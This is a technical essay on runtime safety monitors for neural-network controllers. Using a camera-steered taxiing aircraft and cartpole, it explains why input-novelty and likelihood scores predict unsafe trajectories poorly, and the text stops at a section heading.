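# Unusual inputs and unsafe behaviour in closed-loop controllers

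## Controllers, training data and runtime monitors

A controller is the part of a machine that chooses its next action, such as how far to turn a wheel or how hard to drive a rotor. In a learned controller, some or all of that choice comes from a model, usually a neural network, that engineers fitted to examples because they could not write the rule by hand. For example, a camera image of a runway holds thousands of pixel values, and nobody has a formula for computing an aircraft's position from them. A fitted network can usually estimate the position well but still give wrong estimates for some images with full confidence.

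Engineers therefore often add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the system as it operates and raises an alarm. A simpler or more cautious fallback controller can then take over. Many monitors use only the input. They compute a novelty score, which measures how much the current input differs from the training data, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. One common novelty score is a likelihood score, an estimate of how densely the training data lie around the input. These monitors rely on the fact that networks generally do well on data like their training data and worse elsewhere. But operators care about whether the machine is about to do something dangerous, and an input score is only indirect evidence of that.

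### An aircraft that steers by camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) used a simulated Cessna that taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second, guided by a camera on its right wing.

The state is the set of numbers that describes where the system is now. For the taxiing aircraft there are two: p, the sideways distance from the centreline, and θ, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's. The controller has no direct access to either. It gets an observation, a camera image that the software crops, turns to grey and shrinks to 8 by 16 pixels. The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. In this aircraft a neural network estimates p and θ from the image, and a fixed formula turns the estimates into a steering angle φ:

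φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The minus signs steer the aircraft back: if it stands to the right of the line, the formula turns it left. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the action:

p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here v is the speed, Δt is the time step and L is the distance between the front and back wheels, which is 5 metres. With a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft drifts sideways by about 0.87 metres each second, so without correction it would be 10 metres off the centreline in under 12 seconds. A trajectory is the sequence of states produced by repeatedly applying the policy and the dynamics.

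*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) models the camera image as a function of both the system's state and its environment, which includes the weather, the time of day and the camera's settings. The same spot on the runway gives different images in the morning and at night, so the controller may issue different steering commands.

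A safety specification states precisely which trajectories count as safe. Chakraborty and Bansal treat the aircraft as off the runway once it is 10 metres or more from the centreline. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing required TaxiNet, a network for the same task, to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. An aircraft that drifts 3 metres from the centreline and returns violates Boeing's requirement but stays on the runway. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) calls keeping tracking errors small the functional objective and staying between the runway's sides the safety objective.

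A wrong estimate of p is a component error, which is a mistake by one learned part of the system, whether or not it has consequences. A system failure is a trajectory that violates the safety specification.

### Inputs that depend on earlier actions

The taxiing aircraft is a closed loop because the controller's actions change the state that produces its next inputs. By contrast, when a program sorts photographs, its answer to one photograph does not affect which comes next.

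Software tools can prove that small changes to the pixels of a given image will not change a network's output by more than a set amount. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that such a proof covers only one image, so it does not establish whether an aircraft steered by the network will stay on the taxiway. A single bad steering command may be corrected when the next image arrives a second later, while small errors in the same direction can add up. In one of the paper's simulated failures, the aircraft left the taxiway after 26 disturbed images in a row, with no pixel changed by more than 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1.

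*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways in which closed loops depart from the usual assumptions of machine learning. One is that a robot's inputs over an episode are correlated, whereas standard theory assumes that test inputs are independent draws from one distribution. For example, engineers train a car's vision model on shuffled images from many trips in all weathers, but on any one trip the car will probably meet only one kind of weather. An error rate of 1 per cent over all images could therefore mean an isolated mistake every hundred frames, which the loop may well tolerate, or one trip in a hundred on which every frame is wrong.

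The robot's own actions also affect which inputs it receives. Sinha and colleagues describe a delivery drone whose makers fly it slowly and cautiously to collect data on how other craft behave. If the drone then relies on the resulting model to fly aggressively, it will meet situations that the slow flights never produced, and the model may be dangerously wrong about them. The drone can also reduce this risk by avoiding aggressive manoeuvres where data are thin. When an error sends the taxiing aircraft towards the runway's edge, its images show less of the runway, and Chakraborty and Bansal found that the network's estimates were unusually poor on such images.

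### Two senses of "out of distribution"

Here, x is an input and y is the correct answer to it, such as an image and the aircraft's true position. The training data are a finite sample from a training distribution, a joint probability p(x, y) over inputs and answers. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from some other distribution. In practice, an input counts as OOD if it is too unlike the training data according to a chosen score.

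The distribution can change in several ways. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the right answer to each input, p(y | x), stays the same. A standard example is training by day and operating by night. In a label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. A closed loop can cause a label shift by itself. Katz and colleagues trained a network to generate runway images using positions sampled evenly from 11 metres on one side of the centre line to 11 metres on the other, but an aircraft under a working controller spends nearly all its time near the centre line. In a concept shift, p(y | x) itself changes. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone whose motors wear out, so that a learned model of its motion is no longer accurate.

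A score computed from x alone can respond only to a change in p(x), so it misses a pure concept shift, where the inputs look the same but the right response to them has changed. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, report a similar division for controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward). Sensory shifts, such as nightfall, change the observations but not the dynamics, while semantic shifts, such as tyres losing grip, change the dynamics. Until the aircraft fails to turn, a slippery runway may look normal to a camera.

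All of these are facts about distributions, and they suit questions about averages, such as how much a model's expected error will rise in a new country. Sinha and colleagues describe a different sense of "out of distribution", functional uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a particular model will do well on a particular input. Even when operating data follow exactly the training distribution, a model may do badly on rare inputs that its finite training sample barely covered. Functional uncertainty also depends on how the model is used, because doing well could be measured by the quality of the drone's landing instead of the accuracy of its vision.

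Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, take this point further for image classifiers. They argue that a monitor should detect inputs outside the model's scope, which they define as the set of inputs the model gets right. They consider the boundary of the training distribution too vague to use instead. When they brightened a standard set of test photographs in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 80, then 55, then 38, but the step at which the photographs left the distribution depends on the chosen threshold. Even a sharp boundary would not match the model's scope, since models get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong.

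Sinha and colleagues argue that assessing a model's uncertainty on its inputs is a first step but not enough to monitor a whole robot, and I agree. For example, a drone that fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed is in less danger than one that fails to detect a nearby tree.

### Approved operating conditions

Regulators and safety engineers use another boundary, the operational design domain. This is the set of conditions for which a system's makers designed it and under which they claim it is safe, such as certain roads, weather and hours. Unlike the training distribution, which describes a data set, the domain is a written commitment made in advance. Stefani et al. (2026) note that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency requires applicants for certification to demonstrate the domain's "completeness", with verification across all relevant conditions the system might meet.

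Hodge and colleagues illustrate how the boundaries differ, using a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain, so the car's makers never claimed it could read one. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the domain, but the model may never have learned it. The model may also miss a sign that the data covered adequately, because its makers tuned the training for the best overall score. A novelty monitor has a fair chance of flagging the rare sign but is unlikely to flag the one that the data covered.

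Training data can also include conditions outside those a system was designed for. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) examined a public data set for detecting runways from an aircraft on approach. Only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images, about 64 per cent, lay inside the range of positions and angles that they took as the operational design domain. A monitor that accepted everything resembling the full data set would have accepted approaches outside that domain. Their domain monitor compares position and attitude readings with fixed limits, so it needs no likelihood score. An aircraft within those limits but with a noisy camera passes that check but may well fail a novelty check.

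### Four cases

An input can be usual or unusual, and the trajectory that follows can be safe or unsafe. The table gives an example of each combination for the taxiing aircraft. It treats daylight as usual and night as unusual only for illustration.

| Input | Outcome | Example | Input-novelty monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Safe | In 400 daytime simulations by Julian and colleagues, the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the centreline after 20 seconds | No alarm, correctly |
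| Usual | Unsafe | In the morning the network takes a painted side marking for the centreline and steers off the runway (Chakraborty and Bansal) | No alarm: a miss |
| Unusual | Safe | From the same start at night the marking is too dark to mislead the network, and the aircraft stays on the runway (Chakraborty and Bansal) | False alarm |
| Unusual | Unsafe | From another start at night the network cannot make out the centreline, and the aircraft leaves the runway (Chakraborty and Bansal) | Alarm, correctly |

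A monitor's miss rate is the share of unsafe cases in which it raises no alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases in which it raises one. Neither rate means much alone, because a monitor that always raises an alarm has a miss rate of zero, and one that never does has a false-alarm rate of zero.

Dario and colleagues give figures on a related question, whether unusual images are the ones that a runway detector misreads. Their novelty monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flagged any image with an extreme value. Of 2,212 ordinary test images, 64.8 per cent were usual and correctly read, 16.1 per cent usual and misread, 15.0 per cent unusual and correctly read, and 4.1 per cent unusual and misread. The monitor flagged about 20 per cent of the misread images and about 19 per cent of the correctly read ones, which is hardly better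 than flagging images at random.

The monitor was more useful when the researchers corrupted the images. Under the heaviest noise, the detector misread 82 per cent of them, up from 20 per cent, and the monitor flagged every one. Under the lightest noise, the monitor still flagged nearly every image, although the detector read 68 per cent correctly. So errors are more common on very unusual images, at least for this detector. The monitor was deliberately simple, and a better novelty score might distinguish more reliably between images the detector misreads and those it reads correctly. The figures also cover only the detector's errors on single images, with no aircraft responding to its output, so they don't measure how often the whole system would fail.

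### What a safety monitor needs to predict

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) expresses the safety of TaxiNet as the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway or turns too far from its line. At each moment, a runtime monitor needs the probability that the aircraft will violate the safety specification within the next T seconds. A likelihood score is useful as a safety alarm only if this probability is higher after a low score than after a high one, however well the score separates unusual images from familiar ones. The miss rate and false-alarm rate show whether the difference is large enough to act on. The alarm must also come while a fallback controller can still prevent the failure.

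A harder version of the question is whether the score adds anything once the monitor already has an estimate of the state. Two aircraft with equally unusual camera images get the same likelihood score, even if one is on the centreline and the other is 9 metres out with its nose 10 degrees towards the edge. The first has 10 metres in which to recover, while the second will be off the runway in a little over a second, which is time for one more image at one image per second.

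## What a likelihood score measures

Engineers get a likelihood score by fitting a density model to the training inputs. They must then choose a threshold to turn the score into an alarm.

### From training data to an alarm

The simplest such model is a kernel density estimate. It places a small bump K, usually a bell curve of some chosen width, on each of the n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ and averages the bumps:

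p̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ)

An input close to many training inputs lies under many bumps and gets a high value. This method works well with a few variables, but *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) explains that a reliable estimate in high dimensions usually takes a very large amount of data.

A normalising flow copes better with images. It is a neural network f that converts an input x into a vector z of the same size and can be run backwards. Training adjusts f so that the converted data follow a simple distribution, usually a standard normal. The density of x is then

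log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where p_Z is the density of the simple distribution and the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

Many monitors use a substitute for density. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes two common ones. The first uses an autoencoder, which compresses an input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder was trained only on the training data, it should reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as a novelty score. The second passes the input through a trained network, takes the activity of a late layer as features, and measures how far they are from those of the training data.

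Engineers usually set the threshold using held-out ordinary inputs, and might choose it so that the monitor flags 5 per cent of them. That 5 per cent is a share of ordinary inputs, not of safe trajectories, so it isn't the false-alarm rate. In *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation* (2025), a robot hand starts a recovery movement when a likelihood estimate falls below a threshold.

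These formulas include neither the controller nor the safety specification. If someone reversed both signs in the taxiing aircraft's steering formula, the aircraft would steer away from the centreline, but every camera image would keep the same likelihood score. The scores would also stay the same if the permitted deviation shrank from 10 metres to 1.5. The density depends on every pixel, including those the controller ignores. Feature distances are a partial exception, since the features can come from the controller's own network, but they still leave out the steering formula, the dynamics and the specification.

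### Density depends on the coordinates

A density is a probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it depends on how one measures the input. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that this dependence can make anomaly detection unreliable even when the density model is exactly right.

Let x be a standard normal variable. Its density is 0.399 at 0 and 0.054 at 2, so a threshold of 0.1 passes the first point and flags the second. Now record each x as u = Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function, the probability that a random draw falls below x. The point 0 becomes 0.5 and the point 2 becomes 0.977. No information is lost, since anyone can convert u back to x. To get the new density, divide the old one by the slope of the map. The slope of Φ at x is p(x) itself, so

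p(u) = p(x) / Φ′(x) = p(x) / p(x) = 1

at every point, and no threshold can now tell the two points apart. A change of units, say from metres to feet, would do no harm, because it multiplies all densities by the same factor and keeps their order. The order can change when a map stretches some regions more than others.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a reversible change of coordinates can alter the order of points by density in almost any way. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, they construct a change of coordinates after which each point's density equals its score. In two or more dimensions, they can also swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution the same. They argue that, with unlimited data, re-encoding the same information should never change whether an event counts as an anomaly, but it can when anomalies are defined by a density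 threshold.

A camera's sensor, brightness settings and compression amount to a choice of coordinates for its images, and engineers rarely make that choice with anomaly detection in mind. Le Lan and Dinh illustrate the problem with 15,625 generated pixels. Nearly all are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels look like the outliers, but the near-black shades are spread over a volume of colour values 1,000 times as large as the white ones, so both have a density of about 0.001. The grey has a density of 0.0001, so a density threshold flags only the grey.

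One remedy is to divide the training density by a second density that describes the expected anomalies. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. This method requires specifying in advance how anomalies are distributed. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove that plain likelihood is the best possible detector if out-of-distribution inputs are uniformly distributed. Plain likelihood is then equivalent to the ratio with a constant denominator, but whether a distribution is uniform depends on the coordinates. A pixel-based likelihood score therefore has this guarantee only if anomalies are spread evenly over all possible pixel values, which is not true of images affected by nightfall or a dirty lens.

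### High density where no samples fall

Another problem comes from the number of dimensions. Take a vector x of D = 10,000 independent standard normal variables, about as many as there are pixels in a 100-by-100 image. Its log density is

log p(x) = −(D/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the all-zero point. The density is therefore highest at zero. But ‖x‖² is a sum of 10,000 squares that average 1 each, so samples lie at a distance of about √10,000 = 100, and nearly all of them between 98 and 102. The density at zero is about e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times the density at a typical sample, yet in practice no sample ever falls near zero. Probability is density times volume, and there is very little volume near the centre compared with the shell where the samples lie. A likelihood threshold would nevertheless rate the all-zero point as the most ordinary input possible.

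A typicality test handles this case by flagging inputs whose log density is unusually high or unusually low. But it still has the problem with coordinates, because after the mapping to u, every point has the same density and so passes.

### Flows that rate unfamiliar images as more likely

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) made these difficulties widely known in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.39, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the gap comes to about 3,300 bits, so the flow gave a typical house number a density around 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical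 CIFAR-10 photograph.

A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than new pictures of clothing. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect, and averaging five flows didn't remove it. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than new pictures of house numbers, so the effect did not occur in both directions.

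Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to variance. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them, so they lie nearer the middle of the distribution, like the all-zero point in the example above. For a simplified flow, they derived an approximate formula that predicts a higher likelihood for the house numbers whatever parameters the flow learns. They also found that moving an image's pixels towards mid-grey raised its likelihood, as the same reasoning predicts.

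*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) explained more of the mechanism by examining the layers of flows like Glow. Each layer predicts some of the pixels from the others, and the likelihood is high when those predictions are good. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture, so the predictions also work on unfamiliar images, and they work best on large plain patches. Flows can separate two collections if researchers explicitly train them to lower the likelihood of one, but ordinary training does not encourage this. Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that one can alter any bounded density model to give any finite set of other images an arbitrarily high density without changing its values on the training images. Both models then have the same training likelihood, so the outcome depends on the network's design.

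This left unexplained why the flow never generates house numbers, even though it gives them such a high density. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain this using a mixture of two clusters in three dimensions. The familiar cluster is a flat sheet, with spread σ in two directions and a tiny spread ε in the third. The unfamiliar one is a thin line, with spread σ in one direction and ε in two, and only a fraction δ of samples come from it. The centre of the line is denser than the centre of the sheet whenever ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = one in a million and ε = one in ten million, the line is ten times as dense at its centre, but a million draws would produce only about one sample from it. Simple images can vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so they behave like the line. Kamkari and colleagues therefore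 also estimate the number of directions in which an input can vary under the model, and accept the input only if both this number and the likelihood are high. This combination matched or beat the best results of other detectors built on the same models.

Researchers still disagree about the main cause. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) attributes the problem to badly fitting models, while Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect fit wouldn't solve it. Both can be right, since a poor fit may explain a particular failure even if a good fit wouldn't guarantee success. *Resultant* (2024) points out that the simplicity of the unfamiliar images cannot be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for failures on pairs of image collections with similar complexity.

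Kim (2026) proposes another fix in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. The method perturbs each input before scoring it, and perturbs it more strongly the less it resembles stored training examples. Familiar images then get higher likelihoods than unfamiliar ones, as intended. This also happens when the flow receives only meaningless noise in place of the image, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the comparison with stored examples.

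### Scores computed from learned features

The best defence of likelihood is that it should not be computed on pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue that likelihood is not inherently flawed. They used a diffusion model (a generative model that learns to remove noise) to compute it on the features of pre-trained networks, and it performed as well as the leading detection methods.

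Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier trained flows on 1,792 features from an image-recognition network. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The AUROC was close to 100 per cent for flows trained on celebrity faces or on house numbers. It was only 73 per cent for flows trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against house numbers, although the CIFAR-10 images now had the higher average likelihood. The features still have more than half as many dimensions as the images, so the improvement probably comes mostly from what the features represent.

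The argument about coordinates also applies to features. Le Lan and Dinh note that even a small set of features containing only the relevant information can be re-encoded to give any ranking. When a feature-space score works, it is because somebody chose or trained features whose distances suit the task, which is a form of prior knowledge about what should count as unusual.

Evidence about mistakes is more relevant to safety. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, fitted a density model to the features a classifier extracts and found that the classifier's errors tended to occur where those features had low probability. This held for ordinary test images as well as for unfamiliar and deliberately manipulated ones. A score built from a model's own features can therefore help indicate when that model is wrong.

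### Can a detector learn from familiar data alone?

Better features can improve detection, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect all unfamiliar inputs reliably. In their setting, an algorithm trains only on familiar examples. It then receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in unknown proportions, and must classify the familiar ones and flag the rest. Detection counts as learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches the best that its family of rules can achieve as the training data grow. A single rate of improvement must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

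If normal and unusual inputs can follow any pair of distributions, detection is not learnable for any family of detectors that offers a real choice about what to flag, because the two distributions can overlap. For example, clear and failing cameras may both sometimes produce slightly blurred runway images. Whether to flag a blurred image then depends on how common failing cameras are, and training data from clear cameras contain no information about that.

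Forbidding overlap does not always help. Detection remains unlearnable under three conditions:

- for every input, at least one rule in the family would flag it;
- the family has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility that is finite for typical neural networks;
- there is no limit to how many distinct inputs a rule in the family can accept as familiar.

A finite VC dimension makes ordinary classification learnable, but here it is an obstacle because the rules cannot represent every possible boundary, and the unfamiliar inputs may lie anywhere outside the familiar region. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for scores that only rank inputs. If the family of scores can rank any given input last and has VC dimension d, detection is unlearnable once the number of possible inputs reaches (28d + 14) log(14d + 7).

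Without overlap, however, detection with fully connected networks is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, because the taxiing aircraft's 128 pixels, at 256 levels of grey each, allow 256¹²⁸ images. But with one familiar class, the theorem then requires a family containing almost every possible way of dividing those images into familiar and unfamiliar, which no practical network offers. A more useful result covers a finite number of familiar distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single rule comes close to the best possible performance on both tasks for every permitted unfamiliar distribution. Fang and colleagues say that this supports detection of images that differ clearly from the training set in content and style, but they conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to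 work everywhere.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) find the earlier theory too pessimistic. Several of the negative results become positive without the requirement that a single rate cover all cases. The impossibility theorems are therefore a reason to distrust claims of universal detection, but they don't show that a detector for known hazards, such as fog or a cracked lens, must fail.

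### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs would miss some errors, and Guérin and colleagues measured how many. They call catching the inputs that a model gets wrong "out-of-model-scope detection". The ideal monitor for this differs for every model, whereas an ideal OOD detector depends only on the task and the training data.

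The experiments used three image collections as familiar data: CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Each was paired with nine unfamiliar sets. Three contained objects from classes the model had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker has subtly altered to cause mistakes. Testing every pairing on two network designs gave 54 scenarios.

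The researchers first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true labels. In the median scenario with unknown classes, it caught less than 93 per cent of the classifier's errors. The rest were errors on familiar images, which such a detector accepts by design. It did worse on the altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

These percentages depend on the mix of inputs. Suppose a classifier errs on 5 per cent of familiar images and on every image of an unknown class. If the two kinds are equally common, a perfect OOD detector catches about 95 per cent of the errors. If only one image in ten is unfamiliar, it catches 69 per cent. A machine that spends most of its time in ordinary conditions may therefore make many of its mistakes on inputs that an OOD detector does not flag.

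Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors:

- Mahalanobis measures the distance from an input's features to those of the training classes, and counts a deviation as larger in directions where the training data vary little.
- Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the training features and flags anything that falls outside them.
- Maximum softmax probability uses the classifier's confidence in its top answer.
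- Energy combines the classifier's raw scores for all classes into one number.
- The other two apply ReAct, which clips unusually strong activations, before computing the maximum softmax probability or the energy.

The monitors ranked differently depending on whether the task was to catch wrong predictions or unfamiliar inputs. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of wrong predictions, but it did not stand out in the same way on unfamiliar inputs. The benefit of ReAct was also easiest to see on wrong predictions. A developer who chose a monitor from published OOD results could therefore pass over the one that misses the fewest errors. The comparison is limited because none of the six monitors is a flow or another deep density model. All but Outside-the-Box also used the threshold that gave the best result, which engineers could not know in advance for hazards they have never seen.

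In tests by Guérin and colleagues, one network misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. A monitor fitted to the whole training set treats those images as examples of normal operation. When the researchers removed such images before fitting the Outside-the-Box monitor, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no loss of precision. The gain was small but consistent across the scenarios.

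### Wrong predictions and system failures

Wrong predictions are a better target for a monitor than unfamiliar inputs, because whether a prediction is wrong depends on the model in use. But a wrong prediction is still an error in only one component of the controller. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones. This definition treats all mistakes alike, whether or not they lead to unsafe behaviour.

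Suppose the taxiing aircraft's network estimates the heading correctly but adds a constant error of b metres to the sideways position p. The steering formula brings the estimated position to zero, so the aircraft settles b metres from the true centreline. This is within Boeing's limit if b is 0.5, but not if b is 2. If the 2-metre error changes direction from one image to the next, much of it may cancel out. A monitor that compares each estimate with the truth would measure a 2-metre error at every step, whether or not the direction changes.

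Position estimates, unlike class labels, are almost never exactly right, so someone has to decide how large an error counts as wrong. Dario and colleagues define the scope as the inputs on which the model is "acceptably accurate". The acceptable error depends on the aircraft's position, its speed and the specification, none of which is a property of the network.

Checks on the network's internal representation can also miss unsafe behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives another definition of "out-of-model-scope", under which an input is out of scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features its final stage relies on. Such a check could catch an image that looks normal and yields a confident answer for the wrong reasons. But if the aircraft's steering jams, every image may pass the check and every position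 estimate may be correct while the aircraft rolls off the runway.

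## Why a controller can stay safe on unusual inputs

An unusual input causes a system failure only if it makes the model's estimate wrong, the wrong estimate changes the action, the new action changes the trajectory, and the new trajectory violates the safety specification. For example, a strange patch of sky in the taxiing aircraft's camera image is harmless if the network's position estimate doesn't depend on the sky.

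### Parts of the input that the controller ignores

Split an input x into the part r that affects the controller's action and the rest, s. The log likelihood then splits as well:

log p(x) = log p(r) + log p(s | r)

The first term measures how usual the relevant part, r, is. The second measures how usual the rest of the input is, given r. The controller's action depends only on r, so a fall in the second term does not affect it. But the monitor adds the two terms, so a fall in the second can trigger an alarm by itself.

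Suppose that 64 of the aircraft's 128 pixels show grass, which the network ignores, and that each pixel varies independently around its usual value in a bell curve. If a dry summer makes the grass paler and shifts every grass pixel by two standard deviations, log p(x) falls by 2 per grass pixel on average, or 128 in total. Among ordinary images, log p(x) has a standard deviation of about 8, so a threshold that flags 5 per cent of them lies about 13 below the average. Almost every image with dry grass would raise an alarm, although the steering commands would be the same as over green grass.

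Scoring only r would solve this, but engineers rarely know exactly what a network ignores. An input can be irrelevant to the task and still affect the network. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) describes a test of this on cartpole, a standard control problem in which a controller moves a cart left and right to balance a pole on top of it. The controller also receives facts about the system, such as the pole's length. The researchers added irrelevant numbers to these inputs, held them at 1 during training and set them to 0 during evaluation. A network's weight on an input that always equals 1 acts like an added constant, so training won't necessarily remove it. When the input drops to 0, the constant disappears and the network's output can change.

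### Models that generalise

A model may also respond correctly when the relevant part of the input is unusual. In cartpole, when the pole leans to the right, the correct action is usually to push the cart to the right, whatever the gravity or pole length. A network that has learned this rule can apply it in states it has never encountered.

In *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers trained a cartpole controller with push forces between 7 and 13 and pole lengths between 0.45 and 0.55. They used an information bottleneck, a training penalty that discourages a network from keeping more information about its input than it needs. They tested the controller with forces of 80 and 160 and pole lengths of 1.7, 3.4 and 6.8. It earned one point for each step with the pole upright, and scored more than 195 in every combination of force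 and length.

Whether a model generalises depends on the model as well as the input. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) tested 16 cartpole networks on a much longer platform, shifted well away from the one in training. Eleven achieved low to mediocre average rewards, while the other five did better. A novelty score fitted to shared training data would have rated the starting position the same for all 16, so it could not have distinguished the two groups. The correct push for balancing a pole is the same anywhere along a track, so the 11 networks probably relied on the cart's position more than they needed to.

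A network can even balance the pole without any training. In *The Difficulty of Cartpole* (2020), 50 of 2,000 small networks with random weights kept the pole up for the full 200 steps. These networks had no training data, so no input could be familiar to them. The result also shows that cartpole is easy, and a controller for a harder problem may generalise less well.

A wrong estimate may leave the action unchanged. A cartpole controller chooses only between left and right, so an error matters only if it reverses that choice. The taxiing aircraft's steering formula, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, combines two estimates into one number, so errors in them can cancel. If the network overestimates p by some amount and underestimates θ by 1.68 times that amount, the steering angle stays the same.

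### Feedback that corrects errors

When an error does change the action, the controller may still correct the result at the next step. In the simplest example, the state x(t) is a single number, such as the distance from a centreline, and the target is 0. From here on, x stands for the state instead of an input.

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t)

u(t) = −k(x(t) + e(t))

Here a describes how the state changes without control, u is the action, k is the strength of the controller's response and e is the error in its estimate of the state. With a = 1.1, an uncontrolled deviation grows by 10 per cent per step, so a deviation of 0.1 would pass 1 after 25 steps. Putting the second equation into the first gives

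x(t+1) = (a − k)x(t) − k·e(t)

Each step multiplies the existing deviation by a − k and adds the effect of the latest error. Applying this repeatedly gives

x(t) = (a − k)ᵗx(0) − k[e(t−1) + (a − k)e(t−2) + (a − k)²e(t−3) + …]

If |a − k| is below 1, the starting deviation and the old errors fade away. Suppose that no error is larger than E. The terms in the square brackets then add up to at most E(1 + |a − k| + |a − k|² + …), which equals E/(1 − |a − k|). The long-run deviation is therefore at most

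kE / (1 − |a − k|)

With a = 1.1 and k = 0.6, this is 1.2E. If the system is safe while |x| stays below 1, a lasting error of 0.5 is harmless because it leads to a deviation of at most 0.6. A single error of 1.5 is larger than the limit of 1, but if it occurs when x = 0, the deviations that follow are 0.9, 0.45, 0.225 and so on, all below 1.

The density of the input appears nowhere in this bound. An ordinary image and a bizarre one have the same effect if they produce the same error in the same state. But several other things do matter:

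- **Duration.** A lasting error of 1.5 in one direction produces a deviation of 1.8, which is unsafe, although a single error of that size was safe.
- **Direction.** An error of 2 that changes sign at every step produces deviations of only 0.8 in the long run. If it keeps the same sign, the deviation reaches 2.4.
- **The current state.** From x = 0.5, a single error of −1.5 moves the system to 1.15, which is unsafe, while an error of +1.5 moves it to −0.65.

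The strength of the response matters too. The table shows the largest deviation for three values of k, starting from x = 0.

| Response k | Lasting error of 0.5 | Single error of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.5, unsafe | 0.225, safe |
| 0.6 | 0.6, safe | 0.9, safe |
| 1.1 | 0.55, safe | 1.65, unsafe |

A weak response limits the harm from one bad image, but it also corrects deviations slowly, so the effects of a lasting error build up.

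### Limits of feedback

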